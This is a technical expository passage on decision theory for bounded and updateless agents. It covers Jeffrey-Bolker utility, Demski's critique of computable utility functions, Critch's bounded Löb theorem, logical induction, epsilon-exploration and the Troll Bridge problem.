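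If counterfactuals are judged by proof length, they depend on how the world program is written as well as on what it returns. If PA can prove in k steps that the agent doesn't take an action, every conditional about that action has a proof only a little longer than k. Proof length can then pick out a consequence only if the consequence has a much shorter proof that doesn't rely on the action being ruled out. Adding a long, pointless calculation to the world program could make that proof too long. The conjecture would then no longer pick out a consequence, although the program would return the same number.

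Policy-dependent source code requires a utility function closer to Dai's original one. A world program that contains the agent's actual code describes only worlds where the agent has that code. To evaluate other policies, the program must treat the code as a variable. The agent must also use its own utility function to score worlds where its code is different, even if the version of itself in those worlds would want something else.

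Utility is hardest to define for impossible worlds. In a possible world, the agent's payoff is a single number, but an impossible world might contain both "the payoff is 10" and "the payoff is 0". A utility function defined on outcomes has no rule for this case. If a world is a collection of sentences that needn't obey logic, a utility function for it has to take sentences as input.

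## Utility assigned to sentences

In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory in which utility attaches to propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "the agent takes one box". An agent assigns a probability and a value, which Jeffrey called desirability, to each proposition it can consider. The value measures how good it would be to learn that the proposition is true. Propositions combine through "and", "or" and "not", and the theory doesn't require them to be built from complete worlds.

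### The averaging rule

Suppose that A and B can't both be true. A has probability 0.2 and value 10, and B has probability 0.3 and value 0. The value of "A or B" is the average of the two values, weighted by probability:

V(A or B) = (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 2 / 0.5 = 4.

An agent with a utility function over worlds satisfies this rule automatically, because the value of a proposition is then the average utility of the worlds where it is true. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory doesn't require such a function, and there the rule constrains values the agent already has. Suppose an agent values "I take the job" at 5. It then considers its future colleagues, and assigns a 70% chance to pleasant ones (value 6) and a 30% chance to unpleasant ones (value −2). The average is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−2) = 3.6, so the agent has to revise at least one of these numbers, but the rule doesn't determine which.

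The agent picks the action whose sentence has the highest value. In an updateless version, the sentences describe policies, such as "agent() returns policy f", and the agent uses the probabilities it had before any observation. This is evidential decision theory applied to policies, because a sentence's value is an average over the ways it could be true. One critic distrusted the framework for this reason. Abram Demski, who defends it, accepted the point but noted that James Joyce, a prominent causal decision theorist, also favours the framework.

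Like conditional probability, the rule divides by the probability of the sentence, so it is undefined for an action the agent has ruled out.

### Demski's case against utility functions

In 2020 Demski used this theory to argue against a view he called reductive utility, in which a world is a complete physical description and utility is a computable function of such descriptions. Like Dai's utility over program histories, such a function has to identify things such as beauty or consciousness from a description of quarks. An agent that assigns utility to propositions can start with beliefs about chairs and people, add beliefs about quarks later, and keep its original values.

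Demski's more technical objection concerns computability. Each world is an infinite string of 0s and 1s. A utility function is computable if some program can take any world and any margin of error, then halt and output a number within that margin of the world's utility. Suppose you can press a button on any day, and a 1 in the string marks the day you press it. Pressing it is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10.

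1. Suppose a program calculates this utility to within 5. Given the string of all zeros, it must halt with an answer no higher than −5.
2. It has read only finitely many digits by then, say the first thousand.
3. Change the next digit to 1. The program reads the same thousand digits and gives the same answer, but the utility is now 10, so the answer should be at least 5.

No such program exists, but the preference is easy to state, and an agent that values propositions can act on it. In Demski's example, the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing the button and 1/2^(t+1) to pressing it on day t, then updates as the days pass.

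| Days without pressing | Chance of ever pressing | Value of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

Pressing now is worth 10, so the agent presses at once.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agency, replied that such utilities are discontinuous because two worlds can agree for arbitrarily long and still differ in utility by 20. An agent with a discontinuous utility may have no optimal policy. For example, if pressing on day t is worth 10 − 1/t and never pressing is worth −10, waiting one more day to press is always better, so no day is best. Kosoy finds these preferences strange and poorly motivated. She also suggests a simpler way to avoid defining utility over quarks, which is to define it over a coarse description of the world and treat physics as something the agent learns about how that description behaves.

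Demski answered that he wants a theory to cover every preference that nobody can exploit, so that it doesn't exclude preferences people may actually have. Where no policy is optimal, he would look for a limit on how much the agent loses, though he conceded that this is harder for utilities than for beliefs. He expected the broader theory to lead to better guarantees, but he hadn't shown that it does and called the idea an intuition.

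Another critic thought the example relies on a badly chosen description. With only two worlds, "pressed" and "never pressed", the utility is trivial to calculate. But two worlds are too few to represent what the agent sees, because it observes particular days. One could instead add a digit at the front of the string to record whether a press ever happens, but then some strings would describe no world. For example, a 1 followed by zeros forever would describe a press that happens on no day.

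A more serious problem, raised in a review of Demski's argument, is that the values of propositions can be uncomputable too. Suppose someone picks a program at random, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. An agent can calculate the probability of any finite record of days. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can calculate. The table above therefore depends on a convenient prior, and in general the agent can only estimate the values. Demski hopes that logical induction will supply the estimates.

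Demski also drops the usual requirement that the probability of ever pressing equal the sum of the probabilities for each day, because no agent can check this by looking at finitely many of its beliefs. But without this requirement, an agent may be certain that it will press eventually while assigning probability 0 to pressing on any particular day, which looks a lot like procrastination.

The argument challenges a narrower idea than utility functions as a whole, as Demski later acknowledged. One commenter pointed out that a general can see which of two plans makes victory more likely without calculating the utility of either. Nesov's fixed definition of U also did not need to be computable. For example, "U is 10 if the button is ever down, and −10 otherwise" is an acceptable preference in his sense, and an agent may be able to prove which action makes U equal 10.

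### Choices written as text

In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, logically equivalent sentences express a single proposition, so they can't differ in value. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) instead describes an agent that chooses between short programs as written, such as "if the price is below $600, buy 100 shares, else buy none". A program consists of basic choices and tests, which are sentences that may be true or false. The agent also has a theory, here meaning the set of tests it takes to be true whatever happens.

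Their main axiom, cancellation, concerns two equally long lists of programs. Suppose that, for every combination of test results the agent's theory allows, both lists lead to the same basic choices, each the same number of times. If the agent finds each program in list 1 except the last at least as good as its counterpart in list 2, it must find the last program in list 2 at least as good as the last in list 1. Otherwise it would favour one list over the other even though both lead to the same choices.

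Blume and colleagues prove that an agent that can compare all its programs satisfies cancellation exactly when its preferences have an expected-utility representation. The theorem derives a set of states, a set of outcomes, a probability for each state, a utility for each outcome, and a function from states to outcomes for each program. If the agent can't compare some programs, the theorem gives a collection of probabilities and utilities, and the agent ranks one program at least as high as another only when its expected utility is at least as high under every member of the collection.

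These numbers are far from unique. Suppose there are two basic choices, a and b, and one test, t. The agent's ranking from best to worst is a, "if t then a else b", "if t then b else a", b. Any probability for t above 1/2, combined with any utilities that put a above b, will reproduce this ranking. Blume and colleagues also caution that separating the agent's beliefs from its desires makes sense here only if something outside their theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

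Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, also describe the basic choices with sentences. The act do(φ) means making φ true in some unspecified way. A policymaker might compare do("the minimum wage is $15") with do("true"), which amounts to doing nothing. The description leaves open what else changes, such as how many businesses shut down. From the agent's preferences, their theorem derives states, a probability and a utility for each state, and a function that picks, for each starting state, the closest state where φ is true. Stalnaker's account of conditionals uses a similar function, but here the agent's preferences determine what counts as close. If X and Y are complete descriptions and the agent in some state is indifferent between do("X or Y") and do(X), then X is at least as close to that state as Y.

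"Or" therefore works differently in the two theories. If bringing about A is worth 10 and bringing about B is worth 0 wherever the agent starts, then do("A or B") is worth 10 or 0 in each starting state, depending on whether A or B is closer to that state. The 4 from the averaging rule is the value of learning that A or B is true.

The theorem derives counterfactuals from preferences, using a function that picks the closest state. UDT seems to need such a function for its logical counterfactuals, but an agent that is still working out whether to prefer do("agent() returns 1") to do("agent() returns 2") can't use that preference as a premise.

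### Equivalent sentences the agent has not connected

In Nesov's second version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs agent2(), a different program with the same output as agent(). The sentences "agent() returns 1" and "agent2() returns 1" are therefore equivalent, but suppose the agent hasn't proved this. The agent's probabilities and the payoffs are as follows.

| | agent2() returns 1 | agent2() returns 2 |
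|---|---|---|
| agent() returns 1 | 0.4, $1,000,000 | 0.1, $0 |
| agent() returns 2 | 0.1, $1,001,000 | 0.4, $1,000 |

The averaging rule gives "agent() returns 1" a utility of (0.4 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5 = 800,000. It gives "agent2() returns 1" a utility of (0.4 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000) / 0.5 = 1,000,200. The values differ because two of the cells describe impossible situations that the agent can't yet exclude. Once the agent finds the proof, it gives those cells a probability of 0, and both sentences have a utility of 1,000,000.

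An agent can't value all equivalent sentences alike from the start without knowing which sentences are equivalent, and no program can decide this for arithmetic in general. Blume and colleagues note that even with finitely many tests and only propositional logic, checking whether a test is consistent with the agent's theory is NP-complete, so every known method can take impractically long. It seems more reasonable to require the agent to equalise the values of two sentences when it has a proof that they are equivalent, and to find the easy proofs.

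The formal results leave room for this. Cancellation, applied to lists with one program each, makes an agent indifferent between programs that its theory makes equivalent. If the agent accepts all of propositional logic, it must therefore treat these two conditions as the same:

- (t1 and t2) or t3
- not ((not t1 and not t3) or (not t2 and not t3))

Few people would see this at a glance, so Blume and colleagues prove a second version of their theorem, in which the truth of one test implies nothing about the truth of another unless the agent's theory connects them. Some states then make one of these conditions true and the other false, so these states are impossible worlds in the philosophers' sense. An agent that would pay more for a bet on one condition than on the other still maximises expected utility over this larger set of states.

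The axioms in Bjorndahl and Halpern are stricter and imply that do(φ) and do(ψ) are equally good whenever φ and ψ are equivalent in propositional logic. Their agent can still react differently to "every citizen earns at least $15 an hour" and "every business owner pays employees at least $15 an hour", but only if these are separate basic sentences in its language.

### What a bounded agent gains and loses

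In the Newcomb example, "agent() returns 2" is worth (0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.4 × 1,000) / 0.5 = 201,000. The agent therefore takes one box without having proved that the two programs agree. Slepnev's proof search would have returned its default action here. But whether the agent chooses well depends on its probabilities. If it gave each cell 0.25, one box would be worth 500,000 and both boxes 501,000, so it would take both.

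The agent also becomes sensitive to wording. In an experiment published by McNeil and colleagues in 1982, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 100 surgery patients, 90 survive the operation and 34 are alive after five years. For radiation, the figures are 100 and 22. When the researchers presented these results as survival, 18% chose radiation, but when they presented them as deaths, 44% did. In the model of Blume and colleagues, these people maximise expected utility correctly unless their theory includes "90 of 100 live if and only if 10 of 100 die". This explains the result, but it also means expected utility by itself rules out very little.

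A trader who knows more logic than the agent can exploit it. Suppose φ and ψ are equivalent, but the agent hasn't proved this. It will sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true, and buy for 60 cents a ticket that pays $1 if ψ is true. If the trader makes both deals, the payouts cancel and the trader gains 10 cents. The agent can stop this once it finds the proof, but to be safe from every trader, it would need to find every proof. Demski asks only that an agent not be too easy to exploit.

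### Whether one choice needs expected utility

Nesov has argued that coherence gives an updateless agent no reason to have preferences of the expected-utility form. The usual arguments show that some combinations of choices in different situations conflict. An updateless agent chooses a policy once, so it makes no other decision that could conflict with that choice. One could ask what it would have chosen if some policies had been unavailable, but it never faces that choice.

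*On The Independence Axiom* discusses the Allais paradox at length. In the first of its two problems, people choose between A, which gives one million euros for certain, and B, which gives an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between C, an 11% chance of one million, and D, a 10% chance of five million. Most people choose A and D. Each choice fits some utility function, but no utility function fits both, because preferring A means that 0.11 × u(1) is more than 0.1 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0), where u(1) is the utility of one million, and preferring D means that it is less.

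Now suppose a fair coin determines which problem an updateless agent faces. It makes one choice among four policies.

| Policy | Nothing | One million | Five million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 44.5% | 55.5% | 0% |
| A and D | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| B and C | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| B and D | 45.5% | 44.5% | 10% |

"A and D" gives the same overall chances as its reverse, "B and C", and these chances are halfway between those of the other two policies. An expected utility maximiser can therefore pick "A and D" only if it finds all four policies equally good. Another agent could strictly prefer this mixture and so violate independence. But nobody could detect the violation from a single choice or exploit it through a series of trades.

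This also limits what it means to call the agent an expected utility maximiser. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* reports others' earlier observation that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility for some utility function. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing dominated strategies, meaning ones that are worse than an available alternative. The best-known theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, assumes independence as one of its four axioms.

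An agent that violates independence may pay to adopt a plan before a coin toss and then pay again to abandon it. *On The Independence Axiom* describes two ways to avoid this. In Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice, the agent keeps to the plan that looked best at the start, much as an updateless agent does. A "sophisticated" agent instead predicts what it will want later and makes only plans it will carry out. Readers of the essay replied that keeping to a plan does not show that an agent violates independence, since expected utility maximisers do it too. One reader also doubted the essay's favoured alternative, an agent that maximises the long-run growth of its wealth, because they took this to be equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of final wealth, which is ordinary expected utility maximisation.

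Another participant in the discussion with Nesov noted that one could give UDT any complete ranking of lotteries, including one that violates independence. Nesov doesn't count this in favour of updatelessness. He thinks some kind of consistency between decisions is a natural requirement, and that a theory that doesn't include it is flawed, just as expected utility theory is flawed because it makes agents update when they shouldn't.

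Nesov's argument seems right about consistency between choices. But a bounded agent reaches even a single choice through many smaller valuations. If these break the averaging rule, the choice depends on how the agent happened to divide up the possibilities. So even an agent that will never make a second decision has a reason to follow the rule.

However, the averaging rule is weaker than independence. Let f be the policy "A on heads, B on tails", with a fair coin. Then V(f) = 0.5 × V(f and heads) + 0.5 × V(f and tails). The rule doesn't require V(f and heads) to depend only on what happens on heads. An agent may value "f and heads" at 10 because f produces B on tails, but value A on heads at 0 under a policy that produces A on both heads and tails. If the agent's sentences can mention whole policies, it can satisfy the averaging rule with any ranking of policies. Independence follows only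 if the value of each branch depends on that branch alone, which is the assumption an updateless agent has the least reason to accept.

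## Estimating utility with limited reasoning

In the Newcomb example with two unconnected programs, the agent took one box or both depending on the probabilities it gave to sentences it hadn't proved. The averaging rule constrains those probabilities but doesn't determine them. An agent with limited time must therefore rely on the proofs it has, or find a way to estimate what it can't prove.

### Proof search with a length limit

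Slepnev's agent searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. This limit doesn't necessarily protect it from self-fulfilling proofs, because Critch's version of Löb's theorem applies to proofs of bounded length.

Let p(k) be a statement about a program whose limit is k. Suppose PA proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. By Critch's theorem, PA then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, if f grows fast enough. The required growth rate depends on how much longer a proof becomes when PA has to verify it in code. Critch expects the increase to be roughly proportional in a well-designed proof system. If so, any f that grows faster than log k is enough, including f(k) = k.

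The logarithm comes from the length of numerals. A single proof that covers every k has a fixed length, and applying it to one value of k adds little more than the digits of k. Even 10¹⁰⁰ has only 333 binary digits. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. Choose a length g(k) that grows faster than log k but stays well below f(k). A version of the diagonal lemma supplies a statement S(k) equivalent to "if PA proves S(k) within g(k) characters, then p(k)".
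2. If PA does prove S(k) within g(k) characters, it can check that proof and extend it to a proof of p(k). For large k, the extended proof still fits within f(k).
3. By assumption, p(k) is then true. This establishes "if PA proves S(k) within g(k) characters, then p(k)", which is S(k) itself.
4. The argument so far covers all large k at once, so it has a fixed length. Applying it to one k adds about log k characters, and the result fits within g(k). PA has therefore proved S(k) within the limit, and p(k) follows.

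Step 4 resolves the worry that Slepnev's readers had about his cooperation proof, which also needed a limit greater than the length of a proof that mentions the limit.

Critch applies the theorem to FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate when k is large. To show this, let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof within k characters, the search finds it and FairBot cooperates, so the theorem applies and p(k) is true for large k. It can seem that both copies would find no proof and defect, because each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them got it right at first. Critch extends the result to programs with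 different code and different limits, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof about the other.

But even a very high limit doesn't help an agent in a world where no action has a provable exact utility. Such an agent needs probabilities for mathematical claims.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Ordinary probability theory does not allow such probabilities. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then this is a mathematical fact and follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that obeys the laws of probability must be at least as sure of a conclusion as of any statement that implies it. Since the agent is certain that 1 + 1 = 2, it must also be certain of the digit.

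*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces these laws with a weaker requirement, described in terms of a stock market. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence. Meanwhile, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain everything PA proves in at most n characters.

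A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares based on past and present prices. It is efficient if the time needed to compute its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each day, we value the trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values consistent with the sentences proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

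For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day spends a finite amount before the theorem prover proves the sentence, and gains 50 cents every day after that. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10. If the prices never change, the trader can do this every day.

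The criterion allows mistakes as long as no efficient trader can use them to make unlimited money at limited risk. A logical inductor may therefore lose 10 cents to a trader who knows that two sentences are equivalent, as in the earlier example where they were priced at 50 and 60 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines the traders into one large trader, including more of them each day, and looks for prices at which this trader buys and sells almost nothing. Sentences about the prices themselves make this difficult. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise will trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require trades to vary continuously with prices, so that a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither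 at some price in between.

Several guarantees follow from the criterion:

- The price of each sentence converges. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the theory refutes. A sentence that the theory can't settle ends up strictly between 0 and 1.
- If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long its proof is.
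- If exactly one sentence in each of a series of groups is true, the prices within the nth group on day n approach a total of 1, even if nobody can yet tell which sentence it is.
- If no efficient method can predict certain digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10%.

The guarantee about theorems helps with a problem that Slepnev's agent can't solve. Suppose an agent faces a series of Newcomb problems, and each time the predictor runs a different program whose output matches the agent's choice. Each match is a theorem, because PA can prove what both programs return, but the proof may be too long for the agent to find before it chooses. A logical inductor will still learn to expect a match in each new problem before it can prove it.

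These guarantees are about the long run. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor, so the criterion doesn't ensure that the agent's beliefs are any good on the day it has to act. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory doesn't estimate how much computation a given task needs or set an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their algorithm is impractical. It also can't focus its computation on the sentences that matter for a decision.

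### The expected value of a definition

We can turn prices on sentences into an estimate of a number. Garrabrant and colleagues consider any formula that the theory proves to define exactly one number, which lies between 0 and 1. The formula needn't give a way to calculate that number. One of their examples is "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, and 0 otherwise". Nesov's U, a number with a fixed definition and an unknown value, fits this description once we rescale it to lie between 0 and 1.

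To estimate U with precision k, the agent averages its probabilities that U exceeds 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to (k − 1)/k:

E(U) = (1/k) × [P(U > 0) + P(U > 1/k) + … + P(U > (k − 1)/k)].

For example, let k = 4, and suppose the agent's probabilities are as follows.

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| U > 0 | 1 |
| U > 1/4 | 0.8 |
| U > 1/2 | 0.4 |
| U > 3/4 | 0.2 |

The estimate is (1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.6.

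The method rounds every value of U up to the next quarter. For example, if U is 0.6, it exceeds 0, 1/4 and 1/2 but not 3/4, so it passes three of the four tests and counts as 3/4. Rounding down instead would give 0.35 with the same probabilities, so if the probabilities are coherent, the exact average lies between 0.35 and 0.6. The gap is always at most 1/k, and Garrabrant and colleagues shrink it by using k = n on day n.

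The more obvious method of multiplying the probability of each interval by a value in that interval and adding up the results can give an impossible estimate, because a limited agent may not have noticed that U can't be in two intervals at once. If it gives probability 0.9 both to "U is between 1/2 and 3/4" and to "U is between 3/4 and 1", then even using the lowest value in each interval, the total is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.125, which is higher than U can be. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because the result always lies between 0 and 1, even when the agent's probabilities are inconsistent.

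### Choosing by conditional expectation

The agent can now choose the action a with the highest expectation of U conditional on A = a, where A is again the agent's own output. To compute this expectation, it replaces each probability in the formula with a conditional probability, which is the price of "A = a and U > i/k" divided by the price of "A = a". Suppose "A = a" has a price of 0.5 for each of the two actions.

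| Sentence | Price together with A = 1 | Given A = 1 | Price together with A = 2 | Given A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U > 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| U > 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| U > 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| U > 3/4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expectation | | 0.6 | | 0.5 |

The agent takes action 1, without having proved an exact utility for either action.

The rule becomes unreliable when the agent is nearly sure that it won't take an action. In the series of Newcomb problems, suppose the agent has learned to assign probability 0.99 to the predictor matching its choice. If it assigns probability 0.5 to taking one box, mismatches can account for at most 0.01 of that, so the prediction is right with probability at least 0.98 conditional on taking one box. But if it assigns probability 0.01 to taking one box, mismatches could account for all of it. The agent would then be certain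 of finding the box empty if it took only one. It would expect $0 from one box and $1,000 from both, so it would take both, find $1,000, and see nothing to correct its mistake.

Traders have no incentive to correct it either, as long as the agent avoids action 2. Suppose the price of "U > 1/2" conditional on action 2 is 0.1, and a trader knows it should be 0.9. The trader can buy one share of "A = 2 and U > 1/2" and sell a tenth of a share of "A = 2", at no net cost. If the agent takes action 2, the trader gains 90 cents if U > 1/2 and loses 10 cents otherwise. If the agent takes action 1, both sentences are false and the trader gains nothing.

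A rich enough trader could even keep a false estimate in place. *passing troll bridge*, a post about variants of logical induction, imagines a trader in the five-and-ten problem that bets heavily that the agent will be mauled by wolves if it takes the $10. The agent believes this and takes the $5, so the trader never has to pay. The post points out that a proof that the $10 is safe would end this trader's influence. A bet on a proved sentence can't lose, so the standard algorithm would then let even a small trader bet an enormous amount against the mauling. The post's author strongly suspects that the order in which proofs arrive can lead a logical inductor to settle on taking either bill.

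When the price of an action is exactly zero, Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional probability to 1 because this simplifies their theorems. An agent that used this convention would assign a utility of 1, the highest possible, to any action it was certain not to take, and would therefore take it. The convention has the same effect as playing chicken, but it doesn't apply to an action with a price of 0.001.

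### Forced exploration

The usual fix is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes every action with some small probability ε, so that the conditional bets pay out. A trader who knows that action 2 is good then profits each time the agent experiments, so the agent's estimate can't stay wrong forever, provided the agent sees the results of enough similar problems and can't predict its experiments.

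Experimenting also lowers the agent's average utility. If the best action yields 10 and another yields −10, trying the bad action in 1% of rounds loses 0.2 per round on average, for as long as the agent keeps experimenting. A smaller ε reduces this loss, but the agent then learns more slowly and has to divide by smaller prices. An agent also can't use experiments to learn about an action that would destroy it.

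The results of exploration can also be misleading, as in the security guard example. In the Newcomb series, if the predictor doesn't foresee experiments, an agent that normally takes both boxes will find an empty box whenever it experiments with taking one. Exploration then confirms the agent's false estimate of that action's utility.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* tells a story based on a problem that Sam Eisenstat found. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll underneath will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and staying 0.

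In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge only if PA is inconsistent, and the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10. This is the counterexample to the proof-length conjecture with different payoffs. PA again proves that crossing leads to the bad outcome, which here is the statement C, "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Demski derives C from Löb's theorem instead of Gödel's. Suppose PA proves C and the agent crosses anyway. Then PA also proves that crossing yields 10, so it can prove both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. So C is true if PA proves it, and by Löb's theorem PA proves C.

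The agent stays and gets 0. Demski doesn't object to this choice, since the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that relies on PA can't prove PA's consistency. But he finds it strange that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Demski shows that a similar argument keeps even an agent that weighs probabilities from crossing. If the agent thought the bridge would blow up with probability p, crossing would be worth 10 − 20p, so it would cross whenever p was below one half. Demski's agent follows a form of the chicken rule: it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, and stays if it assigns probability 0 to staying. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if they are equal. It gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes. The troll blows up the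 bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

1. Suppose PA proves C. Unless its probability of crossing is 0, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it stays.
2. If it crosses anyway, it can only be because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge, so the agent gets −10.
4. So if PA proves C, then C is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves C.

The agent is now certain that crossing yields −10, so it stays. The size of the penalty makes no difference. Even if being blown up yielded −0.000001, the agent would stay, because the proof makes it completely sure of an explosion, and crossing is worthwhile only if it is less than 99.99999% sure.

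Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts exploration as a dumb reason to cross. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10 in a particular round. An agent that crosses in that round must be exploring or following the chicken rule, unless PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge in each case, so the rest of the argument is unchanged. Demski reports that an agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then find the proof and never cross again. His post doesn't include the derivation for this case.

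A reader objected that these arguments assume an agent that knows everything PA proves. The reader thought Löb's theorem would no longer apply if "provable" meant "within reach of the agent's search". Demski replied that the bounded version of the theorem covers this case under some extra assumptions, and cited Critch's paper.

### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

One commenter thought the proof-based agent's reasoning was sensible when put in ordinary language. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. The bridge would then blow up, so the agent should not cross.

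Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But she thinks that only bad players endanger their queens, and that a bad player would bungle the remaining moves, so she decides against it. She has rejected the move because making it would be evidence that she is a bad player, before considering whether it works. The commenter answered that a player who isn't sure of the checkmate may reasonably rely on a rule against risking the queen. Demski granted this, and also that a foolish-looking move can be good evidence of more foolish moves to come. He still thought it was circular to call a move foolish only because of the mistakes that would follow it, and to predict those mistakes only because the move is foolish.

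Another commenter argued that someone who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent itself, the commenter said, shouldn't use this inference to decide whether to cross, because the state of its logic determines what it does, not the other way round. Demski agreed and called Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". The inconsistency, like the lesion, would cause both the act and the harm, and avoiding the act wouldn't remove it.

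Some defenders of proof-based decision theory accept that the agent can control whether PA is consistent, and consider the problem unfair. For the proof-based agent, which can't take a calculated risk, the dispute may depend on whether one accepts this kind of control. The probabilistic agent's refusal to cross is harder to defend, and seems to be a mistake. It has no reason to think crossing is dangerous apart from a proof that works only because the agent acts on it, and it ignores odds that it would accept from any other source.

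It is less clear how to avoid this problem. Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the ordinary spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common. A commenter suggested that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. Demski objected that the proof is short, while the agent's other beliefs need a lot of thought before they become reliable. He added that a rule for when to stop would require solving the hard problem of being logically updateless.

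*passing troll bridge* changes how the market treats proofs. In the standard algorithm, a proof that crossing is bad lets some trader bet without limit, so the agent comes to believe it. The post limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell in a day, according to its wealth, and adds a rich trader that buys shares in a safe crossing whenever their conditional price falls below 51 cents. Crossing safely has utility 1, being blown up 0 and staying 0.5, so these purchases keep the estimated value of crossing above that of staying, and the agent crosses. The bridge then blows up only during experiments, so nearly every share pays $1 and the rich trader profits from those who bet against it. The Löbian argument fails because a proof that crossing is bad would no longer ensure that the agent believes it.

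The result depends on an unproved conjecture, similar to the theorem that a gambler who keeps making unfavourable bets eventually goes broke. It also assumes that proofs of explosions don't arrive sooner than proofs of safe crossings. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders can exploit it, though the post claims that it keeps all the good properties Garrabrant and colleagues proved. The author calls the construction hacky. Awkwardly, the agent decides better because it is slower to believe what it has proved, and the accuracy of its beliefs gives no reason for this delay.

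Demski later proposed a more general solution in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He treats counterfactual expectations as subjective, like probabilities, and constrained by only a few coherence rules. An agent can then prove that "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" without having to expect −10 from crossing, so the proof no longer guarantees that the agent stays. In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, he explained that these expectations should come from experience. They have to be accurate for the actions the agent actually takes, and an agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges can expect to cross the next one safely.

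The drawback is that the agent may hold an expectation that contradicts a conditional it can prove. A commenter worried that an agent that ignores such clear evidence might go wrong on other problems. Demski replied that any solution to Troll Bridge must have a drawback like this, and that in this setting the agent would never actually find a proof of such a conditional, because the argument for it no longer works.

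### Testing estimates by acting on them

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) bases its whole account of rationality on experience. It starts by rejecting the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, an assumption that leads to contradictions when the environment can contain a description of the agent. The paper's agent considers hypotheses that recommend actions and predict rewards. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards they predict.

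Suppose an agent faces a long series of Newcomb problems with a predictor that foresees every choice, including tests. One hypothesis recommends taking both boxes and promises $1,000, which the agent gets when it tests the hypothesis. Another recommends taking both boxes and promises $1,001,000, but when the agent tests it, the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. A third recommends taking one box and promises $900,000. When the agent tests this one, it gets $1,000,000, so it has a reason to keep taking one box. The agent never has to work out what would follow from an output that its program doesn't give.

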